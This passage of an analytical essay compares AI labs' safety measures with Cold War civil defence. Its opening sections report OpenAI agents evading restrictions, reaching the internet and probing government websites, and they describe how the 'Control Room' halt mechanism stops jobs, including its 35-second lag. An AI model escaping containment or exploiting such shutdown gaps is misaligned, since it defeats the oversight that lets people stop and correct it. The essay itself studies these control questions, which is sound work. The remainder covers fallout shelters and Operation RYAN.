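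If the alert had the highest priority, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allowed. It is also possible that OpenAI had added an automatic stop since August and that it failed. Either way, the incident revealed a weakness that the August announcement had not. OpenAI could detect the problem quickly, but neither its software nor its staff responded with a prompt stop.

OpenAI's next steps were more drastic than in August. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment instead. Abandoning a model in the middle of training is a more persuasive sacrifice than a short delay, because the company can't recover the computing it has already used. OpenAI restarted its other work after adding, according to 日本時事新聞, two separate layers of protection against the same kind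 of escape.

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had also misbehaved on US government websites. Its November account says the pause began on September 20, but an Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, says the decision was made on the day of the announcement. If OpenAI's dates are right, rivals had no public sign of the pause for nearly half of its eleven days. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, so rivals knew this pause might not be the last.

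OpenAI used the second pause to argue for a stricter rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, proposed that labs be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that this was an aspiration and that AI was not yet ready for such rigorous arguments. The rule would still give rivals more to check than a promise to be careful, if labs let outsiders see the documents.

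### How the November system works

OpenAI's new halt mechanism, Control Room, tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research systems, including training, evaluation and data processing. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the clearest description of how it stops them. When a monitor finds something dangerous, it sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permission checks for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

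Control Room works on the systems that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each of their own programs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. This makes it harder for a model to escape a shutdown by attacking the mechanism, but it also means that a fault in one system can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. A lab that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept that risk.

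The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to stop a job. In September most of the delay came after the alert, when staff should already have made that decision or carried it out. If staff again took two hours to decide, Control Room would save very little time. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would avoid the delay in that case. Less clear-cut behavior, such as a model that seems to be deceiving its testers, may still need a person's judgment.

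Control Room is also a system for research. Phoenix reported that OpenAI has other arrangements for shutting down models serving customers. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its employees use a model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. At that stage the company relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring than on isolation. A foreign government worried about AI that helps to build better AI would care a great deal about this internal use, but could learn little about it from the 35-second figure.

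Press reaction was muted compared with the response to the bunkers. Phoenix's report for Chinese readers was neutral and technical, and drew no conclusions about American intentions. In France, *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) treated the system as a repair, noting that a model had evaded its restrictions and that an alert had not produced the expected stop. Neither article suggests that the mechanism itself frightened anyone. Olivier's article suggests that people who knew about the events of September would see Control Room more as an overdue correction than as evidence of unusual restraint.

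### Slowing down together

OpenAI's leaders called for wider coordination as well as pausing some of their own training. On August 18 Altman wrote that the whole field would need to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that labs and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. In September Altman publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down so that safeguards could catch up.

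TechSpot reported that this support had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement between AI labs to delay better models could look like a violation even if their motive was safety. Labs that want to slow down may therefore need official permission to promise each other that they will. This may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and why the employees sent their letter to the government.

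OpenAI's plans became more specific over the autumn. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that labs act collectively while governments change the labs' incentives and help monitor them. By December the company was proposing limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each successive limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact limit or how a lab would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance.

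OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. A lab won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are slowing down too. A common measure of progress could help reassure them, although rivals would still have to trust that OpenAI was reporting its best models.

In the same proposal, OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause hurt its competitive position. The company had an interest in saying so, since it was asking for rules that would also bind its rivals. It did not claim that other labs had followed its example, though that would have strengthened its argument for pausing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had made a related criticism in September, saying that the world needs "predictable,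 verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than pauses that each company decides on for itself.

The most prominent attempt at coordination was Altman and Amodei's joint appeal to the Security Council for a US-led coalition on AI safety standards. It came three days after OpenAI's model got online and two days before OpenAI told the public. The diplomats listening and Michael Kratsios, who rejected the appeal on behalf of the White House, therefore had no public information about the failed shutdown. Knowing about it might have made the appeal seem more urgent or Altman less persuasive. Kratsios objected to constraining development with new international rules, and a better halt mechanism would not have answered that objection.

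The proposal might also fail to reassure China. A US-led coalition might stop American labs from racing one another, but Beijing could easily see it as a way for Washington to write rules for everyone else. The Chinese government would need a way to check American labs, and a say in when they should stop, before their restraint could make much difference to its own plans.

### Laws to force a shutdown

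American lawmakers were already interested in halt mechanisms before OpenAI's failed. By August 10 they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, shared on his official website. A run of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had prompted the push. OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping an agent then gave the bill's supporters a better example, and *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connected it directly with their campaign.

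The bill is therefore a response to failures of control rather than to labs' preparations for them. Pressure for a law does not appear to have eased after August 18, as it should have if OpenAI's pauses had reassured Congress. By late September, a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach was under way, and lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. Still, executives told Axios in October that they believed no AI regulation could pass at the time.

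A legal duty to keep a kill switch raises problems that OpenAI can avoid by deciding for itself when to use Control Room. If the government can give the order, the law has to specify which official may give it and on what evidence, because waiting for a court could take longer than the emergency. Letting one official act alone would be faster, but it would also let the government threaten a company for political reasons.

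The law would also have to define what gets shut off. Stopping a training run mostly hurts the lab, while shutting down a released model could seriously disrupt every business and hospital that depends on it. A law narrow enough to avoid that disruption would leave many dangerous systems running. And no company can switch off the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

A duty that applies to every American lab could either stabilize or destabilize the race. It removes the fear that a domestic competitor will keep training while the others stop. But some foreign officials already treat private AI companies as extensions of the American state, and giving the president or a cabinet secretary control over when the companies' models run might strengthen that view. To reassure these officials, the power would have to be clearly limited to stopping systems.

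Governments outside the United States had a more basic complaint about late notice. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, and Australian authorities heard about it only in September, TechSpot reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Prompt notice would probably be more useful to a government in that position than a faster shutdown, because it can't protect its systems from an incident it doesn't know about.

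China has also made preparations. Its national emergency response plan, which the government revised in early 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. The plan came out more than a year before OpenAI's first pause, so it wasn't a reaction to the pause. It suggests that Beijing regards AI accidents as something a government has to manage. Officials who already think this way have less reason to take an American halt mechanism as a sign that something extraordinary is about to happen. How they interpreted it is unknown, and Phoenix's neutral article can't be taken as their view.

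### Whether the halt mechanism reassured anyone

There is little sign that the pauses changed what rival labs or governments did. Toner approved of the August pause and Adler called such changes a good first step, but neither runs a competing lab or a government. The most promising reaction on record is that Anthropic became more open about its own pauses, though it had several other reasons to do so. The White House rejected international rules during OpenAI's second pause, before the public knew about that pause. By late September, according to a TechSpot headline, Jensen Huang was saying that labs that can't control their systems should shut down. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use.

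There is just as little sign that the pauses and the halt mechanism alarmed anyone. Lawmakers worried about escapes and hacks instead. Competitors had little reason to wonder why OpenAI needed to be able to stop a model in 35 seconds, because the reason was widely known after July. A bigger concern than the announcement is that a lab that trusts its halt mechanism may be tempted to try riskier training.

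September's failure damaged OpenAI's credibility by giving rivals reason to doubt that it can carry out its own procedures. The company had published a procedure for stopping a run quickly, but about a month later a run went on for hours after an alert. Rivals may still have become more confident that OpenAI means well, because it showed in August that it was willing to give up some time for safety, and showed this again when it abandoned a model and stopped its most advanced training.

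Disclosing the delay may have repaired some of the damage. OpenAI published a timeline that made it look bad, and a company that reports its own failures is easier to believe when it reports a success. But the disclosure counts for less because keeping quiet would have been risky. Other organizations were already finding and publicizing what OpenAI's agents had done on government websites.

OpenAI has since tested its containment by having its strongest models try to break out, but competitors have to take the company's word for the results. An outside evaluator could run an unannounced drill, time it from the first sign of trouble to the last output, and publish the result even if it was unflattering. If several labs agreed to the same drill, each would learn whether its rivals were able to stop, but it still wouldn't know whether they would choose to.

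## The American fallout shelter program, 1957 to 1963: did it alarm the Soviet Union?

The nuclear arms race left a better record of people's reasons than the AI race has so far. Between 1957 and 1963, the US government rejected a national system of fallout shelters, began one, and then let it run short of money. Officials argued about the plan in secret meetings, and the minutes are now public. Two Soviet officials wrote down what their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said just after President Kennedy asked for shelter money in a televised speech.

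A fallout shelter protects people from radioactive dust, which can kill far from a nuclear explosion. It does little against the blast, so it helps people in a small town downwind more than people in the middle of a bombed city.

### Eisenhower turns the shelters down

In 1957 the civil defense agency proposed a shelter system costing about $32 billion, and President Eisenhower appointed a committee to study it, as Blanchard recounts in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (1985). It became known as the Gaither Committee, after its first leader, H. Rowan Gaither, and reported in November, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The committee, formally the Security Resources Panel (1957), gave top priority to the bombers and missiles that would strike back after an attack, and recommended spending another $19 billion on them over five years. Shelters, better air defenses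 and a defense against missiles formed a second group of measures, which would cost $25 billion in total.

The panel wanted shelters mainly to save lives, but it also thought they would make American threats more credible. It argued that while the population was unprotected, both the Soviets and America's allies might doubt that the United States would use its bombers in response to anything less than a direct attack on itself. It also warned that other countries might mistake the shelter program for a retreat to a "Fortress America" unless the government made it part of a wider foreign policy.

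Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that if the United States protected its own people from radiation and left the British and French without shelters, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

The council returned to the subject in January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records three predictions of how the Soviets would respond. Leo Hoegh, who ran the civil defense agency, wanted $22.5 billion for shelters, or about $125 a person. He thought they would help deter the Soviets by convincing them that the United States could survive an attack and would therefore retaliate. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied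 that if shelters were such a deterrent, the Soviets might strike before construction was finished. Vice President Nixon doubted that the Soviets would care whether an attack killed 40 million Americans or 60 million.

None of them offered any evidence about Soviet thinking, and the council spent more time on how Americans and Europeans would react. Dulles feared that "burrowing into the ground" would make Americans less willing to stand up to the Soviets. The head of the US Information Agency expected Europeans to conclude that Washington had given way to war hysteria, and Eisenhower had heard in Europe that a large shelter program would push the continent into neutrality. The minutes also record Dulles remarking, perhaps as a joke, that the two superpowers might sign an agreement not to build shelters.

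The council accepted fallout shelters in principle but refused to start the program, and it told officials to avoid presenting the United States as a nation "preoccupied with preparations for war". According to the minutes, cost was only one consideration and did not decide the matter. Blanchard gives more weight to Eisenhower's wish to balance the budget and his hope of easing tensions with Moscow. Either way, the government held back a protective measure partly because of how it would look, though it worried most about alarming its allies.

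### Kennedy asks for insurance

Kennedy revived the idea on different grounds. On May 25, 1961, he told Congress that civil defense "cannot deter a nuclear attack" (speech republished by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). He argued that only the power to retaliate could do that, and that shelters were not needed for deterrence if a country had that power and could not replace it otherwise.

But deterrence depends on the other side calculating rationally. Kennedy wanted shelters for cases where deterrence fails, such as an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war. He called them insurance that Americans "could never forgive [themselves] for foregoing" if a catastrophe came.

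Two months later, on July 25, Kennedy brought up shelters again in a speech about a possible war. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in West Berlin. Kennedy responded in *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961) by asking for $3.247 billion more for the armed forces. He wanted to enlarge the Army from 875,000 to about a million men, double and triple draft calls, gain authority to call up reserves, and keep bombers in service that the Air Force had been about to retire. He also asked for $207 million for civil defense, 6 percent of the new money, largely to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings.

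Congress approved the whole civil defense request, which according to Blanchard it had not done since the Second World War. The public took the speech more seriously than Kennedy had intended. He had promised to tell every citizen how to protect their family, and a craze for private shelters followed. American Heritage quotes a woman on the West Coast as typical of the mood: "I don't see what else we can do about it."

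In 1962 Kennedy asked Congress for $695 million, partly to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to build public shelters. Congress never passed the law this required, and it cut funding for existing programs to about half of the previous year's. Blanchard gives several reasons. The Berlin crisis had eased, and Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the funding, thought shelters were worthless. Kennedy had also lost some enthusiasm after seeing the shelter craze, and members of Congress noticed.

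The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened people into asking where their nearest shelter was, and in 1963 the House passed the shelter bill. Thomas's subcommittee then cut a request for $346.9 million to $87.8 million. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," Thomas said. When Kennedy died that November, surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces in existing buildings, but officials had stocked only 14 million of them.

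The shelter program would have been poor evidence that the United States was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. Congress had cut the program after one good year of funding, and most of the shelter spaces had no food or water. Soviet diplomats could follow all this in American newspapers.

### Would shelters make leaders bolder?

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had already made the argument that Kennedy avoided. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn argued that civil defense would make an American threat to use nuclear weapons first credible. He distinguished deterring an attack on the United States from deterring other extreme acts, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Deterring an invasion would, in his view, require a president to make such a threat, and the Soviets would believe it only if they thought the United States could survive Soviet retaliation.

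Arthur Waskow, a historian and peace researcher, opposed shelters for much the same reason that Kahn wanted them. He thought that if Americans came to believe they could live through a nuclear war, they would find one easier to contemplate, and the Soviets would feel provoked. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, defended shelters simply as protection, arguing that they save lives and can't be used to attack anyone.

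Wigner's point is true, but it doesn't answer Waskow, who worried about what a protected government might do next. Kahn and Waskow largely agreed that shelters would make American leaders bolder, but disagreed about whether that was good.

They could both have been wrong, because shelters embolden a leader only if the leader expects the surviving country to be worth governing. Kahn estimated that a nation that lost 40 million people could rebuild its economy in about 20 years. But Nixon had told the council that the United States would be finished after 40 million deaths, and Eisenhower, discussing casualties on the scale his advisers were predicting, doubted that anyone could rebuild civilization within a century. A president who agreed with Nixon and Eisenhower would have almost as much reason to avoid war even if the country had shelters.

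Kennedy tried to justify shelters as insurance, without making a threat. But a shelter that the government stocked in case of an accident would also protect people in a war that their president had chosen to risk. Kennedy asked for the shelter money while promising to fight, if necessary, for West Berlin, 110 miles inside East Germany. That was the kind of commitment that Kahn thought shelters would make believable. A suspicious reader in Moscow could easily have ignored the explanation Kennedy gave in May.

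The American government did not stick to that explanation either. Blanchard reports that by early 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was calling civil defense "an integral and essential part of our overall defense posture".

### What Khrushchev complained about

When Kennedy gave the July speech, Khrushchev was hosting John McCloy, the president's adviser on disarmament. McCloy had also advised the Gaither panel in 1957, and told Eisenhower then that he had reservations about shelters. If Khrushchev had wanted to complain about the shelter program, McCloy would have been a good person to tell.

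The Soviet record of their meeting on July 27, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), shows that Khrushchev was furious about the speech as a whole, but it contains no mention of shelters. He called the speech an ultimatum and something close to a declaration of war. He objected to what he described as a mobilization, to the call-up of reserves, and to "almost $4 billion more for weapons". He ridiculed Kennedy for ordering new bombers, which he considered obsolete, and warned that if Kennedy began a war he would be the last American president. He also predicted that the Soviet Union would survive such a war.

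Khrushchev told McCloy that he had read the text of the speech, so he had presumably seen the passage on civil defense. He also mentioned reading a Kennedy speech before the two leaders met in Vienna in early June. He may have meant the May address, which contained the original shelter plan, but again he did not mention shelters.

Khrushchev's silence about the shelters in one conversation doesn't prove that he was indifferent to them. He may have thought of them as part of the mobilization, or had worse things to complain about. But he expected McCloy to repeat his words to Kennedy, so the outburst was a deliberate signal. That makes the omission stronger evidence of indifference, because Khrushchev was trying to portray Kennedy as preparing for nuclear war, and a request to stock American basements with food and water would have helped him do it.

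The steps Khrushchev described to McCloy had little to do with civil defense. He said he would sign the German treaty and ask his generals what else to do. He did not expect to enlarge his army, because he thought missiles and hydrogen bombs would decide any war. On August 13 the Communists sealed off East Berlin, and on August 31 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would end its three-year break from nuclear testing.

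The new tests made the arms race worse, and they came within weeks of Kennedy's request. But Khrushchev had announced an increase in his own military budget before the July speech, and 94 percent of the money Kennedy asked for was for the armed forces. Berlin and the troops are enough to explain Soviet anger that summer. The shelters may have added to it, but we can't tell how much from these events alone.

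### "Coffins and tombs"

Soviet officials discussed the American shelters elsewhere, mostly with contempt. The CIA's *Soviet Reaction to the US Civil Defense Program* collected some of their remarks. Mikhail Menshikov, a former ambassador to Washington, twice called shelters futile. Khrushchev's wife told American peace marchers, "We are not getting ready," and said her country was not building shelters because nothing could protect people in a nuclear war.

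In January 1962 the Soviet defense minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, told an interviewer that shelters were "nothing but coffins and tombs prepared in advance", according to Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields*. He added that nobody could sit quietly through hydrogen bomb explosions in any bunker, even a sealed one.

Malinovsky's remark doesn't show whether he thought the program was pointless or was worried about it, because officials would naturally have talked like this in either case. Soviet threats over Berlin worked only if Americans were afraid of a nuclear war, and a president whose voters felt safer might be harder to intimidate. If anyone in Moscow shared Kahn's view of shelters, the sensible response was to tell Americans that shelters would not save them.

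Soviet spending on shelters is a better guide, because Americans were not meant to see it. *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense*, a post on the historian Edward Geist's blog, Sovietologist (2012), summarizes what he found in Soviet archives for the years from 1953 to 1962. The Council of Ministers ordered the building of shelters, which took up most of the civil defense budget. The shelters could not have protected the population from an all-out American attack, but the government built a significant number of them, using a good deal of money that the country could not easily spare.

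So Soviet spokesmen were publicly mocking shelters even though their own government had paid for some. The ministers who ordered those shelters can't have thought every shelter was a coffin, and they may have taken the American ones more seriously than Malinovsky did in public.

Khrushchev seems to have been harder to convince. At the end of 1959, skeptics persuaded him to close the Soviet civil defense program, though the closure did not last. During the American shelter craze, Time's *Russia Shelters on the Other Side* described Soviet civil defense courses for 22 million people, although no one had seen new shelters going up. Many Western observers in Moscow concluded that the country had little or no civil defense planning, which Leon Gouré, an analyst at RAND, sharply disputed. Still, Khrushchev had recently shut down his own program, so Kennedy's probably did not worry him much.

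The best evidence that Kennedy's program affected the race would be a Soviet order to resume building shelters because the Americans had started. Earlier Soviet construction can't have been a response to his program, since civil defense forces there began planning for nuclear war in 1953, eight years before his speeches. *Armageddon Insurance* (Geist, 2019), which draws on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, explains each country's civil defense partly by its own cultural preoccupations and blind spots. If this is right, both governments had reasons to build or to stop that had little to do with the other side's shelters.

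The clearest case of an official citing the other side's shelters as a reason to build is American. At the January 1958 meeting, Hoegh cited a CIA report that the Soviets were taking steps to shelter their people, and urged the United States to "seize the initiative". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, then told the council that the earlier estimate might have been overstated. The American embassy in Moscow had found few visible signs of a program. His own figure, shelter for one-sixth of the urban population, was a guess and might be too high.

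He added that the Soviet program need not determine what the United States did, and the council turned Hoegh down. The uncertain report of Soviet preparations had given Hoegh another argument for a program he already wanted, but it didn't change the decision. American analysts argued about Soviet shelters much more fiercely in the 1970s.

Kennedy's shelters probably did not alarm Khrushchev much. The evidence for this is mainly one conversation, his public mockery, which could have been insincere, and his lack of interest in Soviet civil defense. Soviet military planners may have been more worried, and they had more reason to estimate how many Americans would survive an attack.

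### What carries over to AI labs

Kennedy announced his shelter plans in the middle of a contest, alongside other measures that Khrushchev had far more reason to fear. In 1961 Khrushchev concentrated on troops, weapons and Berlin. News of an AI lab's preparations also tends to arrive with bigger news, as it did with OpenAI's August pause, and people at rival labs who read about a bunker can also read about new chips and models. If they behave as Khrushchev did, they will pay more attention to what a lab can build than to its plans for sheltering staff.

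The two kinds of shelter differ in the source of the danger. American shelters guarded against Soviet weapons, so every life they could save reduced the Soviet Union's power to threaten. That is why Strauss could imagine the Soviets striking before the shelters were ready. A lab's bunker doesn't weaken a rival lab, so the rival has no similar reason to hurry before the bunker is finished. In this respect, an insider shelter should be less provocative than Kennedy's program was.

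A lab's preparations are more worrying than the shelter program in another respect. Kennedy could say that he was insuring Americans against somebody else's mistake, and a Soviet reader could believe him without concluding anything about his plans. A lab that prepares for a disaster its own model might cause could avoid that disaster by not building the model, so outsiders have more reason to ask why it is going ahead.

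The shelter program had no counterpart to an AI lab's halt mechanisms, because shelters cannot stop a war. Khrushchev's apparent lack of interest in the program is therefore some evidence that a rival can ignore protection against its own weapons, but much weaker evidence about how a rival would react on learning that a lab was afraid of what it was building.

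## Soviet civil defense and the war scare of 1983: how intelligence services read preparations

Khrushchev gave little sign of worrying about Kennedy's shelters. When the Soviet Union was building its own in the 1970s, several influential Americans concluded that its leaders were preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. The CIA looked at the same shelters and was much less alarmed. A few years later, Soviet intelligence officers were watching American blood banks and parking lots for signs that the United States was about to attack. Records of both episodes show how trained observers interpreted a rival's preparations.

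### The alarm over Soviet shelters

Every Soviet citizen in the 1970s had to take some civil defense training, and the government reportedly planned to empty the cities before a war. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, each city dweller had a place on a particular collective farm, and each farmer had a list of the people to expect. Evacuees who found no fallout protection would quickly build simple shelters at least 40 kilometers from the city.

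Leon Gouré, who had insisted in the early 1960s that the Soviet civil defense program was real, set out the evidence in his 1976 book *War Survival in Soviet Strategy*. He thought the growing emphasis on shelters made sense for a country that planned to strike American missiles first. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary who had negotiated with the Soviets over nuclear arms, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. He cited a Soviet manual's estimate that evacuation and shelter would limit casualties to 3 or 4 percent of the population, even if American missiles hit the cities.

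T. K. Jones, who worked for Boeing, told Congress later that year that Soviet industry could recover from a nuclear war within two to four years. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes argued in *Commentary* in 1977 that the country had lost perhaps 60 million people to wars, famine and purges since 1914. He thought Soviet leaders would accept losses that no American president would.

These claims mattered because evacuating Soviet cities would weaken the American threat to destroy them. Nitze feared that the Soviets could then destroy America's land-based missiles and leave the president to choose between giving in and starting an exchange that would hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union.

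An evacuation would take days, though, and Americans would see it. They would have time to send more submarines to sea and get more bombers ready to fly. The manual was also a weak source, since it had to persuade citizens that the training was worth the trouble.

### What the CIA concluded

The CIA's public report *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) described a large program, with more than 100,000 full-time workers and bunkers that could hold about 110,000 leaders from all levels of government. But it estimated that blast shelters could hold only 10 to 20 percent of the urban population, or somewhat more.

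Everyone else in the cities depended on evacuation. If the Soviets had only a few hours to prepare, the analysts expected well over 100 million casualties. A week or more of preparation might cut the number to the low tens of millions. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in this protection, and that it would not lead them to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack.

This judgment directly addressed moral hazard and went against the alarmed view. But the CIA inferred it from how well the civil defense program would work, because the agency had little access to what Soviet leaders said to one another about the program.

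The shelter count was also uncertain. According to a CIA note on the drafting, reviewers wanted to cut most of the shelter statistics, which they thought readers could misuse. They also acknowledged that there was little intelligence on the subject.

The cost estimate was just as easy to misuse. The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* estimated that copying the Soviet program in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, roughly 20 times what the US government was spending. But about three-quarters of that was for personnel, so much of the apparent gap came from pricing a large Soviet staff at American wages. The summary also reported that the Soviets were protecting their factories slowly or not at all, which cast doubt on Jones's forecast of a quick recovery.

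A year after the CIA published its study, the Office of Technology Assessment still called Soviet civil defense "a large question mark". Some observers believed the Soviets had massive food stockpiles and meticulous plans for every citizen, while others thought the plans existed mostly on paper.

### Evacuation plans for America

President Carter's administration had begun its own review in September 1977, before the CIA study came out. The National Security Council's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–32* asked a group under the political scientist Samuel Huntington to assess what both countries' civil defense meant for nuclear strategy and whether American policy should change.

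A year later Carter signed Presidential Directive 41, which made civil defense part of the strategic balance with the Soviet Union. Its aims included improving how others perceived that balance and making it harder for Moscow to coerce the United States in a crisis. Carter therefore endorsed civil defense partly as a signal, only months after the CIA had concluded that the Soviet program would not make Soviet leaders bolder.

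The directive also endorsed crisis relocation, a plan to move people out of likely target areas over several days if war seemed close. About two-thirds of Americans lived in such areas, and smaller towns would have had to take them in.

The alarm over Soviet shelters helped get Carter's attention, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had started planning for evacuation in 1974, two years before Nitze's article. One of his aims was to let the United States match a Soviet evacuation. Nitze and Pipes had also distrusted Soviet intentions before they wrote about shelters. In 1976 both served on Team B, a panel of outside experts led by Pipes that accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet ambitions. Nitze mainly wanted new missiles and bombers, and Soviet civil defense gave him another argument for them.

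Spending changed much less than official doctrine. Carter asked for only a little more money, and Congress was unenthusiastic. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a seven-year program costing about $4.2 billion, and Congress again approved much less than he wanted.

Local officials, who would have had to carry out the evacuations, were even less willing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to plan one and gave residents a booklet saying they would have nowhere to hide. Boulder County, Colorado, and many other places also refused. Some officials thought the plan could not work, and some thought that pretending it could would make war more likely. The federal government gave up crisis relocation in 1985. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 259* (1987) then promised to support state and local planning for all kinds of emergencies, as long as the planning also helped prepare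 for an attack.

The Soviet shelters therefore had a limited effect on American policy. They strengthened the case of people who already wanted more weapons or better civil defense, and they made evacuation part of presidential policy, but they didn't persuade Congress to pay for a comparable program or towns to take part.

### How Operation RYAN worked

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would jointly watch for signs of it in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a history written for the CIA, considers several possible causes of the operation. A KGB forecast had concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, Soviet leaders remembered Hitler's surprise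 attack in 1941, and American bombers had begun flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last minute.

Andropov was less certain in private. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He said they were not building factories and palaces to destroy them, and that they hoped to gain enough superiority to win without fighting. Simon Miles quotes this conversation from the Stasi's records in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

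RYAN was based on the idea that no government could launch a nuclear attack without many preparations. Leaders might keep their decision secret, but they would still have to consult allies, move to bunkers and prepare hospitals. Intelligence officers can therefore draw up an indicator list, which sets out the steps a feared event would require, and look for signs of those steps.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) treats increased blood collection as a possible sign of a planned attack. A government planning a nuclear attack would expect retaliation, so it would need more blood to treat its own people. KGB officers were therefore to look for mass donor campaigns, appeals on radio and television, and blood collection in suburbs and rural areas where evacuees might go.

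The signs at shelters included people clearing out unnecessary items and checking the air filters. The signs among officials included several people suddenly leaving the same reception, politicians returning early from vacation, former presidents arriving in Washington, and the president's family leaving unexpectedly for a nuclear shelter. The KGB was also interested in crowded parking lots at the White House, museums that closed "under the pretext of repair work", and the mass slaughter of livestock.

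Most of these signs are changes from a routine, so an observer first has to know the routine. KGB officers in London had orders to learn the habits of British officials and to watch for unusual numbers of lighted windows at night. According to the Nuclear Museum, they also had to watch for changes in the price of blood. British donors gave blood for free, but officials in Moscow had apparently assumed that a capitalist country would pay for it.

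A long list also produces false alarms. The KGB eventually settled on 292 indicators. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates the catalogue to 1984 or 1985, and Miles dates it to 1986. If each indicator had a 1 percent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, analysts would see about three every day, so a sensible analyst would worry only when many appeared together. But a large military exercise also has that effect, because it rehearses what a government would do in a war.

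The compilers knew this was a problem. Their list of signs for officers to look for included unusual activity at NATO headquarters unrelated to large exercises, and troops that NATO was keeping ready "under the pretext to conduct exercises". Officers could therefore treat an exercise as either an innocent explanation for unusual activity or a suspicious sign in itself.

Moscow made the problem worse by requiring officers abroad to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Reports could therefore become more alarming even if no one had grown more afraid. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered RYAN "a burdensome waste of time", but he built a situation center for it and staffed it day and night.

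In December 1983, the CIA completed *Soviet Wartime Management*, a study of how civil defense would help Soviet leaders stay in command during a war.

Historians disagree about how advanced RYAN was by then. Fischer reports that KGB stations received their first instructions in November 1981 and much more urgent ones in February 1983. The 1983 instructions mentioned the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany. The KGB thought these missiles could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. A former KGB officer recalled that RYAN material went into the daily briefing books of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body.

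Miles describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project meant to use computers to weigh all the signs together. Barely a month before Able Archer, the NATO exercise at the center of the later dispute, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Fischer and Miles can both be largely right, because KGB officers could have been sending reports for some time while headquarters still lacked a reliable way to interpret them.

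### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer every year to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from November 7 to 11. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons. The exercise consisted mainly of messages between headquarters.

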